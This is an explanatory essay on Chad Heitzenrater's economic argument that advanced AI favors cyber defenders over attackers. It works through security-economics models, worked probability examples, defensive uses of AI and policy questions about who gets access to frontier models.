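# Chad Heitzenrater on whether AI favors attackers or defenders in cyber operations

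## Why software has been costly to defend, and how Heitzenrater came to the question

Chad Heitzenrater, a researcher at the policy research organization RAND, argues that advanced AI will favor people who defend computer systems over those who attack them, as long as the defenders have AI about as capable as the attackers'. His argument is economic. He reasons that AI lowers the cost of finding and removing flaws in software, and that this cost has long held defenders back.

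Heitzenrater made the argument in 2025 in a RAND "perspective", a short paper of expert opinion. Bono (2026) cites the paper as *The winning economics of cybersecurity in an age of advanced artificial intelligence* in *The Adversarial Discount*, a game-theoretic study of AI in cyber defense. Bono describes Heitzenrater's claim as conditional, saying that AI may reduce the attacker's advantage under the right circumstances. This account of the paper is based on a published summary and later work that cites it, and none of the wording is Heitzenrater's own.

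Nearly all of his stated position on AI and cyber operations is in that one paper. He also co-wrote *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a RAND report whose first author is Zachary Burdette. One of the four competitions is between cyber offense and cyber defense, and one of the report's recommendations is that the US military use AI for cyber resilience. But the report has seven authors and a military subject, so it is weak evidence of what Heitzenrater thinks about software in general.

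His earlier work better explains where the argument came from. In 2016 he was at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, and at the University of Oxford, where the computer scientist Andrew Simpson supervised his thesis. The University of Oxford's *Chad Heitzenrater* page lists several papers from that year, including one that makes a case for the economics of secure software development and another on British cyber security statistics. Their common subject is how much to spend on making software secure, and when.

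### The basic terms, in one case

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system's design, code or configuration that an attacker can use. In early 2017 most versions of Windows had a serious one in the component that shares files across a network. The US National Security Agency knew of it and had built an *exploit*, a working method of using a vulnerability to attack a system, known as EternalBlue. In March Microsoft released a *patch*, a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and in April an anonymous group published the exploit. In May a self-spreading program called WannaCry used the exploit to lock the files on computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. A patch takes effect only once someone installs it, and a great many owners had not installed Microsoft's.

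The *offense-defense balance* compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. In this case it heavily favored the attackers. The makers of WannaCry got their exploit for nothing, while every organization that ran Windows had to find all its affected machines, check that the patch would not break anything on them, and install it on each.

### The older view

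Security specialists have long drawn a general rule from cases like this. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the usual version: defenders have to secure a vast attack surface (all the points where someone might get in), while "attackers need only succeed once."

The rule follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a network has 100 points of entry and its owner has secured each with 99 percent reliability. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 500 points of entry, it is above 99 percent. Bono reaches a similar result in a formal model. A defender who spreads effort over more and more surfaces ends up with almost no effective protection on any of them if nothing learned on one helps detect attacks on another. Practitioners' working rule is to "assume breach", or plan as if a determined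 attacker will eventually get in.

The rule leaves out what happens after an attacker gets in. An intruder who then has to move through the network and steal passwords can be caught at each step. Specialists also disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, collected nine proposed arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one.

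Still, many chief information security officers believed that attackers were gaining on them, according to RAND's *Companies Are Making Cybersecurity a Greater Priority* (2015), a notice of a study by other researchers there. The notice put worldwide spending on cybersecurity at close to $70 billion a year, growing by 10 to 15 percent annually. A year later, Heitzenrater and Simpson began *Software Security Investment* with the same puzzle, that security failures continued even though spending kept rising.

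### Anderson's explanation

The perspective starts from an older answer to that puzzle. In 2001 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, published *Why Information Security is Hard*, a short paper that helped found security economics, the study of how costs and incentives, as well as technology, determine how secure systems are. Anderson thought that perverse incentives did at least as much to keep systems insecure as technical shortcomings did, while many of his colleagues thought that better cryptography, firewalls and access controls would solve the problem. He traced the perverse incentives to several causes.

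One is *network externalities*. An operating system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, because more software and help become available. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so being first matters more than the quality of the early versions. Security also makes work harder for the outside developers a new platform needs to attract. A rational vendor therefore ships early with little security and adds more once customers can no longer easily leave.

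Another is *information asymmetry*, in which the seller knows more about the product than the buyer does. The economist George Akerlof showed its effect in the market for used cars. If half the cars are worth $2,000 and half are worth $1,000, and buyers cannot tell them apart, nobody will pay $2,000. Owners of good cars then withdraw them, and the price falls toward $1,000. Software buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one either, so they will not pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to supply it.

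The remaining cause is that those who could prevent a loss often do not bear it. Anderson's best-known example is cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's fraud complaint had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the complaint. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security than British ones and got better results.

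A later and much costlier case is NotPetya, destructive software that spread in 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and crippled companies far from Ukraine. Khalid, writing in the journal *Policy Perspectives*, reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. Khalid argues that the accounting program's vendor behaved rationally. It decided how much to spend on secure design by weighing its own costs and benefits, and almost all of the damage that better design would have prevented fell on others.

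Anderson used a thought experiment to explain why even a defender with the right incentives and plenty of money would lose. In it, a large product such as Windows 2000 contains 1,000,000 bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need an average of 1,000,000,000 hours to find that particular bug. An attacker working for the Irish Republican Army has a day job and can spend only 1,000 hours a year looking for a way into a British Army computer. The British Army's tester has the source code, a large staff and help from allied governments, and does 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

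If a program has a million bugs and each turns up once in a billion hours of testing, testers find one bug every thousand hours on average. The attacker finds one bug in a year. The defender, who does 10,000 times as much testing, finds about 10,000. That is only 1 percent of the total, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is also about 1 percent. Ten times as much testing, or 100,000,000 hours a year, would raise the chance to just under 10 percent, and an even chance would take roughly 700,000,000 hours. The defender also needs to find every bug the attacker finds, and the attacker finds another each year.

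The example favors the attacker by assuming that every bug is equally hard to find, which means two people searching the same program rarely find the same one. Real bugs vary in difficulty. If some are much easier to find than others, both sides will tend to find those first, and the defender will find more of the bugs the attacker knows about. The result also depends on how much of the total the defender can search. The defender is nearly helpless at 1 percent coverage but has the advantage at 99 percent. Nobody in 2001 could buy that much searching, and much of Heitzenrater's argument is about what happens when AI makes it affordable.

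Garg and Dev open *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* by returning to Anderson's question of why information security is hard. They answer that the difficulty depends in part on the economics of attack and defense. Some economic models reach an equilibrium that favors attackers and others reach one that favors defenders, and powerful language models may shift the outcome from one to the other.

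### From secure development to legacy code

Anderson explained why vendors underspend on security. Heitzenrater's research before he joined RAND asked what they would gain by spending earlier. The standard model of security investment, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, has a single defender choosing how much to spend against a given risk of breach. It implies that the defender should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. Models of this kind mostly took the software as they found it. Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, objected that this ignores the period when flaws are cheapest to remove. They cited estimates of how the cost of correcting an error rises over a system's life:

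| When someone corrects the error | Cost, relative to the requirements stage |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 5 to 7 |
| Build | 10 to 26 |
| Test | 50 to 177 |
| Operations | 100 to 1,000 |

The ranges are wide and cover software errors of every kind. The three noted that there were few good metrics for security. They also distinguished *flaws* (errors in design) from *bugs* (errors in code), and cited the prevailing view that each accounts for about half of all vulnerabilities. The distinction matters for cost because correcting a design error may mean rebuilding much of what depends on it.

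To model early spending, they extended the Iterated Weakest Link model, in which a system has several components an attacker might target, and each costs a fixed amount more to attack than the one before. The attacker knows the true order and targets the cheapest component, while the defender has only an estimate of the order, with uncertainty σ. When σ is zero, each round of spending strengthens the weakest component, and the attacker has to pay more next time. When σ is larger, the defender sometimes strengthens the wrong component and wastes the money. Waiting to be attacked is rational when the defender can respond afterwards, does not know which threats are practical, will not suffer a catastrophe from a breach, and can upgrade cheaply.

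Heitzenrater and colleagues added a pre-release stage to the model, in which the developer pays for architecture analysis, code review and security testing. That work reduces σ and raises the attacker's costs. It also led to a higher return on security spending and lower costs after deployment. These results come from a calculation, not a field study, and the assumptions are generous. The developer is building a new, standalone system, and every flaw found is fixed correctly.

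Most defenders have none of those advantages, and the difficulties Heitzenrater adds to Anderson's account in the 2025 perspective are nearly the opposite of those assumptions. Organizations usually run many linked codebases rather than one new system. Many of these are *legacy code*, old software still in use that is often poorly documented and written without security in mind. A change to one program may break another that depends on it, and the people who understood the connection may have left. Attacks can also spread through these links. Bono points to supply-chain compromises such as SolarWinds, in which attackers got into a supplier's software and the compromise then passed automatically to its customers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) deals with the organizations most exposed to these problems, the "trailing-edge" ones that still depend on legacy software and are slow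 to patch it.

Real software also has many flaws. Anderson made up his figure of a million bugs for illustration, and Heitzenrater's own worked example uses only 1,250 vulnerabilities, but with either number, removing one flaw leaves the attacker plenty of others. A defender who patches only what has already been attacked can do so for years without making the next attack noticeably more expensive.

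Finally, many systems are hard to take offline. A hospital cannot switch off its patient records whenever a patch arrives, and a power company may have to wait for scheduled maintenance. Bono treats this as a lasting asymmetry, because attackers can adapt at once to any defense they meet, while defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that is safe, works with everything else and keeps the service running. Anderson's army tester, who finds 10,000 bugs a year, would send the vendor about 27 a day, and each would need a patch that someone then has to install on every affected machine.

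## His argument that advanced AI favors the defender

Anderson's army tester loses because even extensive testing finds only 1 percent of the bugs. Heitzenrater thinks AI can greatly increase that share.

Heitzenrater argues that AI lowers the cost of finding flaws for both attackers and defenders. The US National Academies similarly describe frontier AI systems, the most capable ones at a given time, as rapidly expanding what both sides can do. He also argues that any system they search has a finite number of flaws. An attacker who uses a flaw leaves it in place, while a defender can remove it so that no attacker can use it. As both sides keep searching, fewer usable flaws remain, and the attacker has fewer options.

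Under this argument, defenders have the advantage even if AI is equally good at attack and defense, because they can change the system. The argument does assume that defenders can fix most of the flaws on the list, and that they fix them faster than new ones are added.

### Risk as a product

Heitzenrater uses a standard formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is how often someone attacks, vulnerability is the chance that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Suppose a company expects ten attacks a year, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and each successful attack costs the company $1 million. Its expected loss is $2 million a year.

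When repair is slow and expensive, it makes sense to work on the other two terms, for example by tracking likely attackers or keeping good backups. The rule to "assume breach" largely takes the middle term, the chance that an attempt succeeds, as given. If AI makes repair cheap, spending on that term reduces expected loss the most per dollar. If the company cut the chance of success from 20 percent to 1 percent, its expected loss would fall to $100,000. Even if attempts doubled, it would be only $200,000.

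Attempts might more than double. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI changes the economics of the marginal attack, the one that is barely worth an attacker's trouble today. Some organizations have underspent on security because they assumed, perhaps rationally, that nobody would bother to attack them. They can expect more attackers and more frequent attacks. If attempts on the company rise tenfold, it has to cut each attempt's chance of success to 2 percent just to suffer no more successful attacks than before. Heitzenrater's argument can still hold, since the vulnerability term can fall further, but only if repair outpaces the threat.

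### Before and after the attacker acts

Heitzenrater argues that advanced AI favors the defender only in the *pre-engagement* phase, before an attacker acts against a system, when the defender can find and fix its flaws. In the *post-engagement* phase, when the defender must detect and respond to attacks, he expects the two sides' gains from AI to roughly cancel out.

The difference follows from the argument about finite flaws. Before an attack, only the defender can rewrite the system. Once an intruder is inside, the two sides do much the same kind of work. The intruder's AI tries to move through the network unnoticed, the defender's AI tries to detect it, and each can adapt as the other improves. Catching an intruder also doesn't reduce the number of ways to disguise an intrusion.

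The defender's advantage also does not extend to attackers who misuse legitimate access. Someone who logs in with a stolen password, or an employee who copies files for a competitor, may not need a flaw in the code. A defender who had removed every software flaw would still have to catch these people by their behavior, which is post-engagement work. If software flaws became scarce, more attackers would presumably turn to stealing passwords and bribing staff, so risk would fall by less than the number of flaws.

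Heitzenrater has a partial answer to this. Permissions are part of a system's configuration, and an account that can open files its owner never needs is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. Defenders can use AI to find such accounts and remove the unneeded access in advance. That would limit what a thief could reach after logging in, though it would not prevent the login.

Other writers doubt that AI's benefits to attackers and defenders cancel out after engagement, but they disagree about which side gains more. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defense has more to gain from automation because offense depends on creative deception. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could gain more than attackers by using their ability to impose delays and frictions, but calls that outcome far from guaranteed. CNAS worries that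 AI systems could conduct an entire attack at machine speed, leaving human defenders little time to respond. Heitzenrater's assumption is cautious by comparison. His conclusion gets stronger if AI also favors defenders after engagement, but if AI strongly favors attackers there, the gains from early repair have to be large enough to outweigh that advantage.

### The worked example

Heitzenrater gives the example of software with 25 million lines of code. At 5 errors per thousand lines, it contains 125,000 errors, and if attackers can exploit 1 percent of those, it has 1,250 vulnerabilities. Anderson's imaginary product had 800 times that number of bugs, but a defender could conceivably work through all 1,250.

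For a defender with 1,000 times the attacker's resources, the paper's published summary gives a figure of 0.064 percent, which is oddly small for such a large advantage. The figure equals 1,000/1,250², and one natural way to get it is to calculate the chance that both sides find a particular flaw chosen in advance. An attacker who finds one flaw at random has a 1 in 1,250 chance of finding that flaw, and a defender who finds 1,000 flaws has a 1,000 in 1,250 chance. Multiplying the two gives 0.064 percent.

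That is the chance that both sides find, say, flaw number 417. But a defender has no special interest in number 417. What matters is whichever flaw the attacker happens to hold. If the attacker already holds one random flaw and the defender has fixed 1,000 of the 1,250, the chance that the defender has fixed the attacker's flaw is 1,000/1,250, or 80 percent. (Adding up 0.064 percent over all 1,250 flaws the two might share gives the same answer.)

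The difference both weakens and strengthens Heitzenrater's argument. If the 0.064 percent is supposed to show how badly defenders did before AI, it overstates their trouble by a factor of 1,250. On his own numbers, a defender who could fix a thousand flaws by hand would already be doing fairly well, so AI has less to improve. But 80 percent is much better support than 0.064 percent for the idea that working through a finite list is worthwhile. It also suggests that the example leaves out the real difficulty. If rich defenders keep losing even though 1,250 flaws are not very many, then either real systems have far more flaws or finding them was never the main difficulty.

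The number of vulnerabilities is also not fixed, because the share of errors that can be exploited depends on the attacker's skill. If better AI raises that share from 1 percent to 2 percent, the same software has 2,500 vulnerabilities, and a defender who has fixed the original 1,250 has fixed only half of them. Heitzenrater could answer that the total of 125,000 errors is also finite, and that if repair is easy enough, a defender can fix them all without first working out which ones an attacker could exploit.

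### How much of the list the defender has to fix

The calculations from here on start from Heitzenrater's numbers, but they are not his.

An 80 percent chance of having fixed any given flaw protects the defender well against an attacker who knows of one flaw. If the attacker knows of ten, found independently of the defender's search, the chance that the defender has fixed all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The attacker therefore has at least one unfixed flaw about 89 percent of the time. If the defender has fixed 99 percent of the flaws, that figure falls to about 10 percent.

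So the vulnerability term in the risk formula does not fall in proportion to the number of flaws. Removing the first 80 percent barely lowers this attacker's chance of having a live flaw, and almost all of the benefit comes near the end. When flaws are easier for the attacker to find, the defender must remove a larger share of them to get that benefit. Against an attacker with 100 independent finds, keeping the chance of a live flaw near 10 percent means fixing about 99.9 percent of the flaws, or all but one of the 1,250.

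The same arithmetic gives the best economic case for Heitzenrater's view. With 80 percent of the flaws fixed, an attacker must find about 3 to have an even chance that at least one is still unfixed, and with 99 percent fixed, about 69. Getting from 80 to 99 percent takes the defender roughly 24 percent more repairs and makes the attacker's search more than twenty times as long. If the last repairs cost about the same as the earlier ones, that is a large shift in the offense-defense balance for a modest outlay. They may well cost more, since the flaws left until last are likely to be the hardest to find or the riskiest to fix.

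He could also object that the 89 percent figure is too harsh, because an attacker often has to combine several flaws. An attacker who needs three live flaws out of ten finds has about a 32 percent chance of getting them when the defender has fixed 80 percent of the flaws, and about a 1 in 9,000 chance when the defender has fixed 99 percent. The assumption of independence is also harsh, because two parties who run similar AI models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. If this overlap makes it 98 percent likely that the defender has already fixed any given flaw the attacker finds, an attacker with ten finds has a live flaw about 18 percent of the time. But the overlap gives this protection only to a defender who searches first. If the attacker searches first, the defender can only use the overlap to identify which flaws to patch urgently.

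### When both sides search more

Making search easier has the same effect as everyone searching more, and economists of conflict have a way to study that. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance changes as both sides invest more. Some older definitions treat it as a fixed ratio: if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, then the attacker needs $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio change with the level of spending. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. One of their measures is how F changes as A and D grow in a constant ratio.

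In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered vulnerabilities, growth in investment helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. They call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. At low levels, extra effort lets the attacker find places the defender has not covered, but at high levels those places start to run out. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as valuable as a wall along half of it, because an army can walk around the half wall. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, apparently in part because of cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that France's defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

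Heitzenrater's 1,250 vulnerabilities show the same pattern. Suppose the defender always finds and fixes 100 flaws for each one the attacker finds:

| Flaws the defender has fixed | Flaws the attacker has found | Chance that the attacker has a live flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 92% |
| 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 89% |
| 1,200 | 12 | 39% |
| 1,250 | 12 | 0% |

A defender who moves from the first row to the second does five times as much work and ends up slightly worse off. So Heitzenrater's argument needs more than easier search for both sides. Search and repair have to become easy enough for the defender to reach the bottom rows. He agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe about where the process ends, but he skips the middle of it, where defenders could remain for years.

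But the ratio need not stay at 100 to 1. In his own example it is 1,000 to 1, and the one vulnerability the attacker finds is still usable only 20 percent of the time. Vendors have some ways to improve the ratio, since they have the source code and one search by the vendor serves every customer.

CNAS doubts that defenders can afford this. The most powerful AI increasingly needs a great deal of computation to run, and it may cost too much to use across a defender's whole attack surface, while an attacker can still afford to target part of it. If a system has 100 components and each costs $10,000 to search thoroughly, the defender pays $1 million to search them all, while an attacker who picks one pays $10,000. Heitzenrater's argument is therefore much stronger for a vendor with a million customers, which would pay a dollar per customer, than for a hospital running software that nobody else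 uses, which would pay the full $1 million itself.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, but it argues that defenders increasingly have the edge in detection. That advantage would come after engagement, where Heitzenrater expects defenders to gain nothing. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, defenders will go through a bad period first even when both sides increase their efforts together, and they have to invest heavily enough to get through it quickly.

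### New code

So far the 1,250 flaws have been a fixed stock, but developers keep changing software, and new code brings new flaws. Suppose it adds 100 a month, and each month the defender removes 20 percent of the stock. The stock settles at 500, where the 20 percent removed equals the 100 added. Starting from 1,250, it falls to 1,100 after one month, to about 700 after six and to about 550 after a year, and then hardly changes. Even removing 50 percent a month would still leave about 200 flaws.

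This is a serious objection to the idea that defenders will eventually eliminate a system's vulnerabilities, but its strength depends on how fast the code grows. Heitzenrater's error rates imply one vulnerability per 20,000 lines, so developers would have to add 2 million lines a month to create 100 new ones, which is a lot for a system of 25 million lines. If they added 1 million lines a year, they would create about 4 vulnerabilities a month, and the total would settle near 21, less than 2 percent of where it began. A mature system that changes slowly could therefore run low on flaws, but one that developers are expanding quickly with AI coding tools may not, because AI also lowers the cost of writing code.

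The removal rate matters as much. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos say that AI is finding bugs faster than anyone can fix them. If so, cheaper search does little to raise the 20 percent and mostly lengthens the list of known, unfixed flaws. CSET also says that the defender's gains depend on keeping up with faster discovery. Heitzenrater's argument depends on repair getting cheaper along with search, which may not happen.

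Repairs can also introduce flaws, but this is a smaller problem. If one repair in twenty creates a new flaw, fixing 1,250 flaws creates about 63 more, and fixing those creates about 3. The defender then makes about 1,316 repairs in total, 5 percent more than planned.

Heitzenrater's best answer on new code comes from his earlier work on spending before release. If developers use AI to catch 90 percent of new flaws before they ship, the number shipped falls from 100 a month to 10, and the stock of flaws settles near 50 even if patching gets no faster. Flaws caught before release also need no patches for customers to install. His argument is therefore strongest for unreleased software and weakest for legacy code, where the flaws shipped long ago.

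## What he says defenders and governments must do

Heitzenrater's argument is weakest for legacy code, which runs much of a country's most critical infrastructure, including power grids, hospitals and government offices. He does not expect cheaper AI to secure these systems by itself. His forecast depends on three conditions, and he proposes a government program to help meet them.

### The conditions

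One condition is *AI parity*, meaning that defenders have AI about as capable as the attackers'. Defenders cannot make up for a lack of parity with extra effort. If the attacker's model can detect all 1,250 flaws in Heitzenrater's example and the defender's model can detect only 1,000, then 250 will remain however long the defender searches, even if the defender fixes every flaw the model finds. The models need not be identical, because a somewhat weaker model with access to the source code may find as many flaws as a stronger one without it.

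Heitzenrater also assumes institutional and international stability. Repairing flaws takes time and involves many organizations, which need a shared way to identify each flaw. Most of them use the numbers in CVE, a public catalog that the US government pays for. In April 2025 the contract to run it came within a day of lapsing before the government extended it. War would test the assumption of stability more severely. A government with a stock of exploits may use them before defenders finish their repairs, and it has a reason to hurry if it expects AI to make the exploits worthless soon.

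The remaining condition is that defensive tools are affordable and widely adopted. Heitzenrater thinks adoption is the weakest point. The WannaCry attack supports his view, since many organizations had not installed the patch even though it was free and the institutions that distribute patches were working normally.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a more recent case. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used stolen passwords and several commercial AI services to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Their owners could have bought the same AI services, and multi-factor authentication has been cheap for years.

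Lower prices can still help, even if nobody changes the incentives that Anderson described. Suppose a repair costs a company $50,000 but saves it only $20,000 in expected losses and its customers $500,000. The company won't pay for it, even though the total savings exceed the cost. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000, the company will make the repair out of self-interest. But if the whole loss falls on other people, the company has no financial reason to make the repair, however little it costs, so someone has to require it or pay for it.

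The National Academies compare the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organizations connected their systems faster than they learned to secure them. They add that societies now depend far more on those systems. The Academies expect attackers to have the advantage in the near term, which makes early adoption of AI defenses more valuable.

### Four uses of AI

Heitzenrater wants defenders to use AI to analyze and repair their existing systems. A model reads the code, looks for flaws, writes a patch and tests whether the program still works. It needs the source code, good tests and some record of which other programs depend on the one it is changing. Legacy systems often lack all of these, so the AI may first have to work out what the software is supposed to do.

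Someone also has to check the results. Suppose a model reports 2,500 possible flaws, half of them real, and an engineer needs four hours to check each one. Checking them all would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work, before any repair begins. Comcast, the US cable and internet company, describes this problem in OODA Loop's *How Frontier AI Is Changing the Economics of Cybersecurity*. The frontier models it tested on its own operations could clearly find vulnerabilities, but the more important question was whether an organization could confirm, rank and fix them in time. AI can also do some of the checking, for example by building a working exploit in a test environment to show that a flaw is real.

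He would also have AI monitor and maintain systems, finding and fixing newly discovered flaws and unsafe changes to settings before an attacker can exploit them. To do this, the AI needs an up-to-date inventory of the system and permission to change it. For systems that cannot go offline, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) recommends funding live patching, which changes a program while it runs.

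Monitoring for intruders is less promising, because an attacker who can run a company's detection software can keep adjusting an attack until the software misses it. GAO describes a testing framework, uncovered in June 2026, in which an attacker's AI agents collected new techniques from security research and tried malicious code against different security products. This fits Heitzenrater's expectation that the two sides' gains roughly cancel out after engagement.

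Defenders could also use AI to vary systems so that one flaw does not affect all of them. Operating systems already do a little of this by placing programs at random locations in memory. AI could go further and write several versions of the same program. An exploit that works on a million machines running identical software would work on only 50,000 if those machines were divided evenly among 20 versions with no flaws in common.

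However, the flaws in different versions would probably overlap. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, because people tend to make mistakes in the same hard parts of a problem. Twenty versions written by one AI model might share even more flaws. A vendor with 20 versions may also have to do much of its searching and patching 20 times.

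The last use of AI that Heitzenrater lists, making formal methods affordable, could change the argument most. *Formal methods* are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a stated specification. Ordinary searching can't show a defender that no flaws remain. Someone who has fixed 1,249 of 1,250 flaws cannot tell that one is left, and against a capable attacker the last few matter most. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found.

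The obstacle to proving software correct has been labor. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, which researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, the 25 million lines in Heitzenrater's example would take about 57,000 person-years.

AI is now removing much of the labor of writing formal proofs. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. If agents can do the same for software, the labor of writing proofs will no longer be the reason formal methods are rare.

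Software poses a further difficulty because someone has to decide what a program should do and write that down exactly, whereas mathematicians already agreed on what the algebra theorem said. A programmer could prove that a hospital's login page admits only people who enter the right password, but the proof would be of little use if the specification left out the page for resetting forgotten passwords. AI can draft specifications, but someone who understands the hospital still has to confirm that they describe what it needs, and for legacy code that person may have retired.

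Users also have to switch to the proven software. The seL4 proof is 17 years old, and most computers still run operating systems that have no comparable proof. Lohn recommends public funding for provable security as well. That funding would pay for better tools but would not make anyone replace a working system.

### The AI for Cyber Resilience Initiative

Heitzenrater's proposal for governments is an AI for Cyber Resilience Initiative. Its most concrete actions would give defenders things that few could obtain alone.

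One step is to gather the source code and designs of critical systems so that AI can analyze them. This would help most with old, specialized software whose vendor has lost interest or closed. But the collection would be a very attractive target, because a thief who copied it could search it with AI too. Leaving the code with its owners and bringing the AI to them would reduce this danger, but would make it harder to find flaws that arise between different companies' products.

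A public program could also provide computing capacity. In the earlier example, a hospital had to pay $1 million to search software that nobody else uses. The program could cover that bill, which makes economic sense because patients and neighboring hospitals bear much of the loss when one hospital's systems fail.

Heitzenrater also wants *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for testing attack and defense. Engineers cannot safely test a patch on a working power grid, because it might trip the breakers. On a realistic copy, AI can try thousands of patches and attacks, and a failure wastes only computing time. A close enough copy is hard to build, partly because operators often do not know exactly what they have installed.

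The most contentious of these actions is authorizing AI to patch systems automatically. In the US government, an official must formally accept a system's security risks before an agency may run it, and a significant change can require a new review. CSET's *Outpaced* calls this process, Authorization to Operate, a major barrier to delivering secure systems quickly to the military, despite decades of attempted reform. If AI writes a patch in an hour and approval takes three months, an attacker has nearly three months to exploit the flaw.

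Officials have reasons to be cautious about letting AI install patches freely. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Installing an update on 1 percent of machines first would limit a failure of that size to about 85,000 computers, and operators could let AI patch freely only where they can quickly undo a change. A government that allows this still has to decide who pays for the damage when a patch goes wrong.

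### Who gets the most capable models

Heitzenrater distinguishes the ecosystem that develops AI from the one that deploys it. AI companies, chip makers and researchers develop it. Software vendors, network operators, regulators and the people who install patches deploy it for defense. A country with the world's best AI laboratories may still have hospitals that run ten-year-old software.

His argument requires defenders to have parity with attackers in the AI they deploy. Suppose a country's best laboratory is six months ahead of its rivals, but its power companies need two years to start using a new model. If attackers can use their own models at once, those companies are in effect 18 months behind. Export controls and research subsidies may lengthen the laboratory's lead, but they don't shorten the power companies' two-year delay.

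Parity also complicates decisions about releasing frontier AI. If developers remove cyber abilities from every model they sell, law-abiding defenders lose them, while a well-resourced attacker may get them elsewhere. If developers release everything to everyone at once, attackers can start immediately, while defenders still have to test and install their patches. Developers can partly avoid both problems by giving defenders access first.

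RAND published the perspective on August 26, 2025 (Schrolle 2025, *SWP-WebMonitor Cybersicherheit und Digitalpolitik*). The following year, Anthropic tried giving defenders such a head start with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to its Claude Mythos model for defensive work. According to *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, about 50 organizations had access for the first two months and about 200 after that. Most were large firms, and smaller ones were probably excluded.

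Starting with large firms makes some sense under Heitzenrater's argument, because a vendor that repairs a widely used program protects every customer who installs the patch. But this approach doesn't protect software that only a small organization uses, so CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges funding and open-source tools for weaker defenders.

In November 2026 Anthropic built the distinction into its products. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A request to find flaws in code looks much the same from an attacker as from a defender, so safeguards strict enough to stop the attacker may also stop a school's only technician, who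 is unlikely to qualify as a cybersecurity organization.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, has proposed giving the government early access to new AI models so that officials can protect military networks and critical infrastructure before a model with new abilities spreads. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, likewise recommend expanding the government's AI expertise and access. But governments also carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency built EternalBlue from a Windows flaw that it could have reported to Microsoft, and early access to a frontier model would give it the same choice many more times. Heitzenrater's forecast depends on the government reporting most of the flaws it finds.

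The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, has warned about concentrated control. Under staged access, a few companies or the government that oversees them decide which organizations have parity, including organizations abroad. A country that could not get the best defensive models for its power grid would have good reason to build or copy one.

Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers have an equivalent model. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, access rules no longer help much, because people who run a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

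If no new flaws appear, a defender with a head start of six and a half months has to remove about half of the remaining flaws every month to fix 99 percent by the end. An organization that waits two months for access has to remove nearly two thirds a month. At 20 percent a month, the rate in the earlier example, about 23 percent of the flaws would remain after six and a half months. Defenders get another head start with each new generation of models, and those who used the last one well begin with fewer flaws. The new model may also reveal that errors once thought harmless are exploitable.

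Governments with their own AI programs may not have to wait for open-weight models. According to CSIS, most assessments suggest that China already has models with these cyber capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can copy from the publicly released models the Pentagon relies on, so they do not need to break into its systems. Restricting access to a model makes such copying harder, but each additional organization with access is another place its outputs could leak from.

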